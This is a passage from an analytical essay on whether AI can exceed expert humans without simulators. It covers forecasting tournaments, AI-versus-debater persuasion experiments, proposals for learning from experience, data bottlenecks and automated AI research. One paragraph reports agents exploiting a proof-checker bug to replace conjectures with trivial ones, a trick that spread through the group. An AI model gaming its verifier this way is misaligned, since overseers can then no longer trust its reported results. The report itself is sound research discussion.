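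| Developer | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two systems) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The superforecasters still ranked first overall that month, with 69.3 points, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. But Cassi's was the first named system to rank above them on market questions.

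A comparison can miss a real difference, especially when it uses few questions. *The copier line* (2026) calculates that the human score comes from 521 dataset questions and only 57 market questions, and that the two groups count equally. The market questions also come from public platforms, so a bot that can search the web may be able to look up the human crowd's forecasts.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to doubt these results, but some of its objections are sound. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so people and models answered different questions, and their scores can be compared only through a statistical adjustment. Its respondents also worry that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the superforecasters by luck. Luck is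 a weaker explanation now that three developers' systems have come so close. The old human forecasts are a bigger problem, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* adds that superforecasting is a team process and that no AI laboratory has accepted its invitation to a proper contest. The first point matters here because the prediction specifies teams. The closest test is a series of matches on Metaculus between a team of Pro Forecasters and a team of the best bots. The Pros finished ahead in all four quarters from July 2024 to June 2025, and their lead was larger at the end than at the start. Those bots are now well over a year out of date. Metaculus (2026) still had the Pros ahead of AI models in February 2026, but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

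### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions, people and bots answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids ForecastBench's problem with old human forecasts. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. Metaculus users then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup.

A bot did win it, on 5 September 2026. AI systems finished first, second and fifth in a field of hundreds, and people finished third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he worked on it for less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars. His bot beat those of four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

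Luck plays a large part in who wins a tournament of fifty questions with hundreds of entrants, so the number of bots that did well is better evidence than the win itself. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months, so it doesn't test forecasts of events years away. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

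Some developers cite their profits instead. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because a bot can check hundreds of markets a week and bet only where the price is clearly wrong, and people who lost money this way have less reason to talk about it.

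By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* rated AI forecasters as equal to or better than the best people on traditional questions. It makes this claim less confidently for conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on these, and its experts think models are still behind top superforecasters. Conditional questions are also harder to practise on, because only one of the two policies being compared is ever carried out.

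So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still stands. AI forecasts about as well as the best individuals, but there is no good evidence that it meaningfully outperforms trained human teams with their own software.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The gap between AI and humans is wider in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

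In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted about something non-political. The AI persuaders were general models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, prompted to persuade by providing information.

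The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, and the top performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Change in views, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
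| Best of 1,154 in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 5 conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching software let debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards, but their results improved by an amount small enough to be due to chance. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

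The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Groups that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

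Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### Whether this tests the original prediction

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats their two predictions as already falsified or soon to be. For persuasion, this is premature, because the experiments didn't test whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Those who give away part of a £1 bonus lose only a tiny amount, and many are glad to have helped a charity. A closer test would pay participants for choosing the better of two options and pay persuaders for talking them into the worse one.

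The experiments also excluded the "simple automated tools" in the prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Because the gap depended so heavily on speed, a debater who could paste in prepared facts might have closed some of it. Text also suits a language model better than it suits a canvasser, who has probably had most of their persuasive conversations aloud.

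Still, the results weaken the argument behind the prediction. In 14-minute chats, an AI system's persuasive effect was more than 50% larger than that of elite debaters, so trained people were not close to the limit of what is possible, at least for political views discussed by text.

### How models improved without a simulator

Language models start with a great deal of relevant knowledge because their training text includes centuries of arguments, sales pitches and political history, along with the reactions to many of them. A model can learn from this record of other people's practice without practicing itself.

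Speed lets models use that knowledge in ways that people can't. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes Preseen's bot reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and following Vatican newsletters for another. Its author still thinks that models generally have worse judgement than people, who learn from living in the world, but no longer considers judgement so important to forecasting. People often use judgement as a shortcut because a full analysis would take a week, but a bot can do that analysis in half an hour.

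Enough real conversations can also replace simulated ones. *Artificial Influence* (2023) anticipated that an AI encouraging patients to exercise could adjust its messages to each patient using what had worked on all the others, and might see more patients than any professional. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow most of the transcripts from these experiments to be shared, partly because transcripts labelled with how persuasive they were could help someone train a more persuasive model.

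But such feedback is a poor verifier. A company can easily record whether a user agreed at the end of a chat, but the follow-up survey suggests that most of that agreement is gone within a year. A model trained on these records would get better at producing short-lived agreement.

Much of the skill seems to have come from general training. Metaculus estimated that software built specially for forecasting improves results about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, so a general model catches up with today's specialised bots fairly soon. The persuasion experiments used general models with only a prompt added. These results are some evidence against claim (b), that skill doesn't spread to tasks outside the training, and they come from much larger models than the game-training experiments used. But AI companies don't publish all their training data, which may include resolved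 forecasting questions or rated arguments.

### What is left of the claim

Archives of past events and human writing supplied a good deal of practice, more than is assumed in (c). But it was never unlimited, and no program could generate new elections or voters and score them correctly. AI still matched the best individual forecasters and surpassed expert persuaders in text. These results contradict the inference in (c) that without unlimited practice, AI must stay below expert human level.

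The results so far don't show that AI can get as far ahead of people in forecasting and persuasion as it has in chess. AI's lead in persuasion disappears when it is limited to human typing speed, and in forecasting it has no clear lead yet. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* proposes waiting a year or two to see whether AI forecasts level off near the best humans or keep improving. If they level off, it will be hard to tell whether the AI ran out of material to practice on or whether nobody can do much better. Researchers could partly separate the two explanations by averaging the forecasts of the best bots and the best people. If the average scored much better than either group alone, both groups would still have been making avoidable mistakes, and neither would have reached the limit of accuracy.

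## Two proposals for extending the method to every domain

According to claim (c), most valuable tasks lack unlimited scored practice, so the overall ability of AI systems stays bounded. Some researchers accept that this practice is missing and propose ways around the problem. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, wants AI to learn from its own experience instead of human data. Others expect AI to master AI research, where a computer can check much of the work, and then invent learning methods that need far less practice in every other field.

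### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. More human data wouldn't contain discoveries that nobody has made. A model trained on the ideas of 1,000 years ago might explain physics in religious terms, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would explain it in Newtonian terms. People got past each set of ideas by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI must do the same.

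They see AlphaZero and the other game programs as products of an "era of simulation". Those programs discovered new strategies for themselves but never got from closed problems with an exact score to open-ended ones. Language models then handled a huge range of tasks by learning from human text, and lost most of that ability to discover. Silver and Sutton want to combine the two strengths through four changes:

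- An agent would learn continuously for months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- It would act on the world directly, by running software or operating laboratory equipment, for example.
- Its rewards would come from the consequences of its actions.
- It would plan by predicting those consequences, and might find ways of reasoning that don't resemble human thought.

The change in rewards matters most for claim (c), because it would replace the missing verifier. Today, a human expert often scores a model's answer by reading it. If the model suggests an unusual cake recipe, the expert may reject it because it looks wrong, so the model can't learn anything the expert fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would have someone bake the cake and report how it tastes. They call this a grounded reward and list dozens of possible sources, including exam results, heart rate,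 energy use, profit and "likes".

None of these measures captures everything a person wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting a neural network choose and combine them for each user. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the network might at first reward the agent mainly for the user's daily step count. If the agent then recommends midnight walks and the user complains of tiredness, the network would give more weight to sleep, so a few complaints could correct a great deal of automatic learning.

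This scheme would supply scores for many tasks that now have none, but slowly. If a new exercise plan takes six weeks to affect resting heart rate, a million users could test about 8.7 million plans a year. They would need five years to match the 44 million chess games that AlphaZero played in nine hours. Each result would also be less reliable than a checkmate, since the user may have caught a cold or changed jobs in the meantime.

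Silver and Sutton's main evidence that the change has begun is AlphaProof. AlphaProof relied on Lean, a fast, exact verifier, so its success is weak evidence that the method will work in health or education.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. The new cofounders include Junhyuk Oh, who led the reinforcement learning for AlphaStar and in 2025 was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company chose Google in June to supply its computing.

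The company's statements about its technology mostly describe what it intends to build. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes its aim of an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Sovereign AI (2026), which invests for the British government, likewise describes systems that will learn beyond the limits of human knowledge. Kahn's September report mentions no trained system, simulator or test result.

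Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of the company's main investors, adds that the system would have no pretraining and would not imitate people. It would learn everything, from basic movement to major discoveries, in "a world built to teach it". Since this world would be built, it is presumably a simulation.

If so, the plan differs from the 2025 paper in two ways. Silver and Sutton wanted agents to learn in the real world, because simulation had failed to prepare programs for it. They also described AlphaProof's success as starting from human proofs, a head start that Ineffable would give up. As in StarCraft II, a program that began with random actions might go a very long time without earning a reward.

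A learner trained without human text would also start without human language. It would have to learn to communicate from the real or simulated people it encountered in training. AlphaZero's success is only weak evidence that this would work, though nobody has shown that it is impossible.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton himself makes one of the strongest objections to learning in simulations. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company called Oak Lab. Their "big world hypothesis", summarised in Sequoia Capital's interview with them, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation that the agent has to keep updating. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data, which is training data generated by a computer, "a big mistake".

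Suppose a program practises running a shop in a simulator. Let ε be how much less it earns in the simulator than the best possible strategy would, and let δ be the largest error the simulator makes about the real earnings of any strategy. Then the program's shortfall in the real shop, compared with the best strategy there, satisfies

shortfall ≤ ε + 2δ

The error counts twice because the simulator may overrate the program's strategy and underrate the best one. If the simulator can be wrong by £500 a week, a program that plays it perfectly may earn £1,000 a week less than it could. More practice reduces ε but not δ. δ is zero in chess, where the simulator contains the real rules, but in a shop it includes everything the programmers didn't think of, such as a rival opening across the street.

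Sutton proposes an agent that never stops learning. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls it "totally curable" and cites an algorithm that he and his colleagues developed. But continual learning doesn't speed up feedback from the real world, so an agent that had to learn mostly on the job would still wait six weeks for each heart-rate result.

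Developers who favour simulation could also train an agent in many different worlds instead of one accurate one. DeepMind did this on a small scale with its Adaptive Agent, which practised on a very large set of computer-generated tasks. An agent that has adapted to thousands of unfamiliar worlds might adapt quickly to ours, even if none of them closely resembled it, and δ would then matter much less. This would work only if the ability to learn carries over from simulated worlds to the real one. The proposal to automate AI research depends on much the same thing.

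### Running out of data

Both proposals are partly a response to what the industry calls the data wall. Genewein and colleagues explain that language models are growing faster than the world's supply of new text worth training on. They cite an estimate that suitable text could run out within this decade. Images and video may last longer, but people can't produce them fast enough either.

Language models can write as much text as anyone wants, but training each new model on the previous one's output can make the models worse, partly because rare facts disappear. If a model mentions a fact in one of every 1,000 documents on average and writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. The successor then can't learn it, and neither can later models trained the same way.

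Genewein and colleagues think developers can avoid this by improving the output before training on it. A model might spend an hour on a question, try several approaches and keep the best answer. Its successor then learns to give that answer straight away, much as AlphaZero's network learned to choose the moves its search had found. With millions of people using a model every day, such answers could become a large supply of training data slightly better than the model's usual work. But the method still depends on a verifier of some kind to pick out the best answer.

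Their other two sources are simulation and interaction. If a good simulator exists or a model can write one, more computing power yields more practice. They conclude that if progress comes mainly from scaling up today's methods, the data wall may slow progress without stopping it.

Genewein and colleagues are less confident that generated data can lead to new concepts. They think a modern model trained only on text from before Newton would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity. On this view, today's models inherit ideas like "force" from people who formed them by observing and experimenting. They call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. To get past it, an AI might have to form ideas from raw observations and test them in the physical world, where tests can run only as fast as chemicals react and organisms grow.

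They add that the barrier might limit single systems but not large groups of them.

### Automating AI research

The other proposal starts with AI research, where practice is easier to generate because a computer can run a researcher's code, train a small network with it and measure how well the network predicts text. If AI systems became better than people at this work, they could design their successors, which would be better still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The proposal's supporters expect it to produce, among other things, a learning method so efficient that AI could learn law or medicine from about as much experience as a person needs.

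Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues against the idea. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doesn't deny that AI research can be automated or that superintelligence is possible. He denies that AI working alone in a data centre would quickly get good at everything else. He gives five premises, here in paraphrase:

1. It is impossible to get good at most things without practice.
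2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most things.
3. Better sample efficiency can't fix this, because most of the data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data can't fix it either.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy.

Reed supports the first premise by pointing to how companies train their models. Mechanize, which sells practice environments to AI companies, has described an engineer spending a week on one environment to correct one observed failure. If skill spread easily from task to task, nobody would need to fix failures one at a time. The modest gains in the game-training experiments are consistent with this argument. The persuasion experiments fit it less well, because general models given only a prompt did better than elite debaters.

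Reed answers such cases as part of his second premise. He thinks models are best at tasks that people already do in text. A program on the internet is the finished work, and so is a written argument. For most jobs, the internet contains only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Reed compares training a model on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. A biography of a president leaves out most of what the president did, and learning to predict its next sentence does little to teach a model how to win an election.

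The third premise is that even a more efficient learner can't learn without something to learn from. This is true, but it doesn't fully support Reed's conclusion. A new employee also starts without any record of how to do that particular job, and gains the experience by doing it. An AI that learned as fast as a good employee would still need experience from outside the data centre, but perhaps only a few months of it.

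Reed gives two reasons for the fourth premise. The first is that AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether their models were really improving at a task outside it. They would have to rely on tests, and a test stops being a good measure once people aim for a high score on it (Goodhart's law). Reed notes that even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software faults. A test of how well a model could run for president would be far less reliable.

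His other reason is that some of the information doesn't exist until people act. Before a new product goes on sale, nobody knows what customers will pay for it, and often the customers don't know either. Reed compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, where he spends weeks preparing a strategy that the other players' choices make useless almost immediately.

This is a good argument that a simulator can't predict a market, but a weaker one against superintelligence, because human managers can't predict the market either. An AI that started out knowing no more than they did could still outperform them by learning faster from the first month's sales. The argument also applies mainly to tasks that depend on other people's choices. The strength of a new alloy doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, though someone still has to make the alloy to be sure how strong it is.

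### Whether a way of learning can transfer

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues the other side. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there, has made the same case to journalists. The essay accepts that trained networks transfer badly, and that after automating AI research, companies would lack data for most real jobs. But it argues that the learning method that produced a network may transfer even if the network doesn't.

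Forethought gives three examples of learning methods that worked far outside the field they came from. They are convincing on that point, but in each case the new field also supplied something that most jobs don't:

| Method | Where it transferred | What the learner still needed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's algorithm | Chess, shogi and Go | Exact rules and tens of millions of scored games each |
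| The transformer, a network design first used for text | Images, sound and robot control | Large collections of data |
| Human learning, which evolved among hunters | Reading, physics and medicine | Years of earlier experience, and usually teachers |

Only the human example involves learning from little data, so much of the argument depends on it. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, points out that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, a tiny fraction of what the self-driving company Waymo needed to train its cars. This proves that such efficient learning is physically possible, but it doesn't show how hard it is to invent. The 20 hours also leave out most of the teenager's practice, because the teenager has already spent about 16 years learning to see, judge distances and guess what other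 people will do.

Reed and Forethought draw opposite lessons from evolution. Reed says evolution drew on a wide range of real problems, and that researchers in a data centre would have no comparable way to tell a good learning method from a bad one. Forethought replies that evolution produced physicists without selecting for skill at physics, and that AI companies could aim for broad transfer deliberately. They would develop a method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, accounting software and government computer systems. They would keep the methods that transferred, and also check them on a few real-world tasks.

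That procedure would probably find methods that transfer between digital tasks. They are less certain to transfer to tasks with slow or disputed results, because every task in the main test gives a quick and fairly clear score. A method could come to rely on such scores without anyone noticing.

The distinction between networks and methods is also blurry. Forethought credits Tom Cunningham with the point that poor generalisation and poor sample efficiency both appear as weak performance where data is scarce, and the essay treats them as one problem. A learner that makes good use of what it already knows needs fewer new examples. So if today's networks generalise badly, today's methods have a fault that better ones would have to correct, and nobody knows how yet.

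### How long it would take to collect the data

Forethought estimates that once AI learns as efficiently as people, gathering the data for a typical job would take months. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. The main obstacle would be companies refusing to share what they know, because an AI trained on it could help their competitors. Forethought thinks high prices and exclusive contracts would overcome most refusals, and expects AI to learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year.

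Reed told Transformer that such a project would take much longer. He thinks even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, the first attempt to train on the recordings would fail, and people would need time to learn how to use them. He expects many such delays to add several years.

A recording also shows only what the worker did, not what would have happened if the worker had acted differently. An apprentice could watch a salesperson for 300 years without finding out whether a lower price would have won the customers who walked away. To do better than the people in the recordings, an AI would have to try things and see what happened.

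### Whether research would keep accelerating

Forethought concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Code is plentiful, but there are few records of how good researchers decide what to try. Forethought also expects two problems after AI reaches human level at AI research.

The first problem is that new inventions come without explanations. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invented a replacement, it would have only its own notes, and current models learn poorly from so little material. Forethought calls this a paradigm tax. The second problem is that experts can't demonstrate anything beyond their own abilities, so AI would have to create its own examples of anything better.

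Forethought thinks these problems would make every step slower but would not stop the steps from getting shorter. Suppose the first round of improvement would take 12 months and each later round half as long as the one before. If shortages of data add 50% to every round, progress still accelerates. But if the delay grows from one round to the next, the acceleration can disappear:

| Round | No shortage | Every round takes 50% longer | The delay factor doubles each round |
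|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |

In the last column, the rounds take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long as they would without a shortage. These numbers are made up, but the assumption behind the middle column is important and hard to check. Genewein and colleagues give a reason to doubt it that they call the evaluation problem. As AI improves, it exhausts existing tests faster, and once it passes human level, people can no longer judge its work by comparing it with their own. They think this could be one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

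They also describe an experiment that shows what can go wrong, even in mathematics. Researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but had no power to stop the others. Their objections suggest that AI could help to police such tests.

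### How far automation has got

AI companies now publish measures of how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure may be inaccurate, though the rise is large.

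Claude's share of the work differs from how much it speeds up research. Suppose the 26% is a share of research time, Claude does its part instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. Research would then run 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. This isn't an upper limit on AI's contribution, because AI can also speed up work that people lead. But it illustrates how the tasks that AI can't yet lead may come to limit the speed of research.

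OpenAI uses a different standard, the "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In "Research acceleration", also from September, it announced that it had reached this goal. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

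Both measures come from companies with an interest in the result, and neither tests whether AI can do research without people choosing the questions. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in an independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

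Two papers are too few to establish a general limit, and both companies have since released stronger models. The authors may also have judged the agents' work partly by how closely it matched their own. Still, the agents did well on the part that a computer can check and badly on the part that requires judgement, which fits what Reed and Forethought both expect.

Building practice environments for AI research and related work also still depends on people. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds such environments, told Transformer that the company needs experts and that a limited number are available to hire. His example is training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, which takes people who are very good at attacking models. He thinks this could change, but says anyone who tries to go too fast now will "just produce slop".

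### What would settle the dispute

Reed and Forethought both think that today's networks transfer poorly and that AI will need data from real work before it can do most jobs. They disagree about whether researchers can find a highly efficient learning method using mainly tasks that a computer can score, and then rely on it in fields where results are slow, ambiguous or dependent on other people. If researchers can do this, AI needs only a little real experience in each field; otherwise, it has to collect a great deal, one field at a time.

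GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, which mildly supports Forethought's proposal. But those games responded instantly and had fixed rules, so they don't test the part of the proposal that Reed disputes.

A better test would compare an old learning method with a new one that researchers developed only on digital tasks. They would train one model with each method, using the same data and computing power, so that the new model had no advantage in knowledge. Then they would freeze both methods and give both models limited experience in real jobs, such as running a small shop, negotiating with suppliers or preparing samples in a laboratory. They would score the models on profits, signed contracts and usable samples.

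Suppose the new method needs a tenth as many examples as the old one on digital tasks. Its advantage there is a factor of 10. A simple measure of how much of the advantage carries over is

T = log(advantage in real jobs) / log(advantage on digital tasks)

If the new method also needs only an eighth as many examples in real jobs, T is 0.90, which would strongly support Forethought. If its advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.1, T is 0.04 and Reed is right about the methods tested. The researchers would have to report every job they tried, because with enough jobs the new method would do well at some by luck.

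The answer might also differ by field. With the new method, AI could learn laboratory work quickly, because a sample is either usable or not, but learn negotiation slowly, because each supplier reacts differently and may never explain a refusal. Automated research could then spread high skill to fields where experiments give clear and fairly quick results, while AI would still have to learn the others through slow experience with people.

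## What narrow results imply for forecasts of superintelligence

Forecasters have used games to estimate how long AI will take to get from ordinary to exceptional human ability, and how much power a system would gain by getting there. Both estimates depend on whether other abilities develop the way skill at games does.

### How long programs took to pass human players

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for AI forecasts, has estimated how long programs took to get from beginner to champion in several games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the clock in 1957, with a program rated about 800, and stops it in 2006, when the program Rybka passed the highest human rating. The group didn't stop it in 1997 because Deep Blue's win in a single match didn't prove that it was stronger than Kasparov overall. Grace (2020), in *Time for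 AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) did the same for three other games:

| Game | Beginner level | End of the interval | Years | What a program had achieved by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | A higher rating than any human |
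| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | A win over the top-ranked player |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Six draws with the world champion, who then withdrew because of illness |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 | A win over one strong professional |

The early dates are rough. AI Impacts couldn't trace the source of the 1957 chess rating and calls its draughts data somewhat unreliable. The StarCraft interval starts with the original game and ends with AlphaStar's win at its sequel, StarCraft II, when AlphaStar was not yet superhuman.

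Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, argued from similar data that general AI would probably take some time to get from the ability of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. If a general system is a bundle of narrow skills, and each skill passes through the human range slowly and at a different time, the system as a whole will also pass through it slowly. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* describes Grace's data as very convincing, although its author had expected AI to pass quickly through the human range.

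Grace also explained why general AI might pass through the human range faster than chess programs did. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of computing power, while a very rough calculation from brain sizes suggests that people would gain about 300 points if their brains doubled in size. If AI came to work more like a brain, better hardware might improve it much faster.

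AlphaZero gives a stronger reason to doubt that the intervals carry over. It went from random moves to overtaking Stockfish in four hours of training, so the gap in skill between a beginner and a champion can't explain why chess programs took 49 years to cross it. Developers spent most of that time inventing better methods and waiting for faster computers. The chess interval is therefore a poor guide to how long progress will take on a task for which they already have the methods and computers.

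More recent intervals are much shorter. AI Impacts (2020) found that image classifiers took three years to go from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report that models have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level in one to two years. For example, when researchers built the science test GPQA in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, leading models had passed the experts.

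These intervals cover a smaller range of ability than the ones for games, because they end at expert level rather than champion level. The choice of tests also makes progress look fast. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, acknowledges that, like most test developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years, and it lists this as a possible source of bias (METR, 2026). A task that AI won't manage for twenty years is less likely to become a test.

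### Why superhuman skill is not unlimited power

Chess also supports the argument that a superintelligence wouldn't be omnipotent, because skill can't change the rules or rescue a lost position. The best chess programs beat everyone from the normal starting position, but an ordinary club player with a king and queen will beat a program that has only its king left.

A head start can also make up for a difference in skill, as it did when Shin Jinseo, given extra stones and time, beat KataGo. By analogy, people who control the factories, money and laboratories might not lose to a much more intelligent system that controls none of them.

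The analogy is limited because a chess player can't gain extra pieces during a game, whereas a system that was better than people at business and persuasion could acquire more resources. Humans might therefore lose their head start.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, make a forecast that depends heavily on such resources. By transformative AGI, they mean AI that developers can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, and that companies have deployed at scale. They list ten things that must happen by 2043, and estimate the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

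| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| Wars don't prevent it | 70% |
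| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying almost any ten would produce a low number, but they think each step is necessary and that they have accounted for how the steps depend on each other.

The second step is close to claim (c), that most valuable tasks lack unlimited scored practice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that many skills take people years of trial and feedback, and that AI would need new kinds of simulation or parallel practice to learn them quickly. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Without a simulator, general models became better at persuasion than experts, but nobody has shown an AI learning an ordinary job from scratch as quickly as a person does.

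The 16% figure for running costs now looks low for work models can already do. Margondai and colleagues mention a widespread claim that models complete some professional tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people. That comparison leaves out the time people spend specifying and checking the work. Harder tasks can still be expensive, as GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 was.

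Robots remain far behind. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

Even if the first three steps in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast were certain, the other seven would reduce the probability to 10.4%. But ASI is defined by cognitive tasks, so it doesn't require cheap robots or deployment throughout the economy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that superhuman AGI wouldn't count as transformative if it were too expensive. Their estimate of less than 1% is therefore not a forecast of ASI.

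### Whether scores on different tests rise together

If all of a model's abilities rise together, progress in mathematics is also evidence about management and medicine. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index comes close to assuming this, because it gives each model a single number based on 39 benchmarks, or standard tests. A curve then links that number to the score the model should get on each benchmark. In its simplest form, the curve is

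expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. If D is 150 and a is 0.2, a model at 150 should score 50% and a model at 160 should score 88%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number per model predicts benchmark scores very well.

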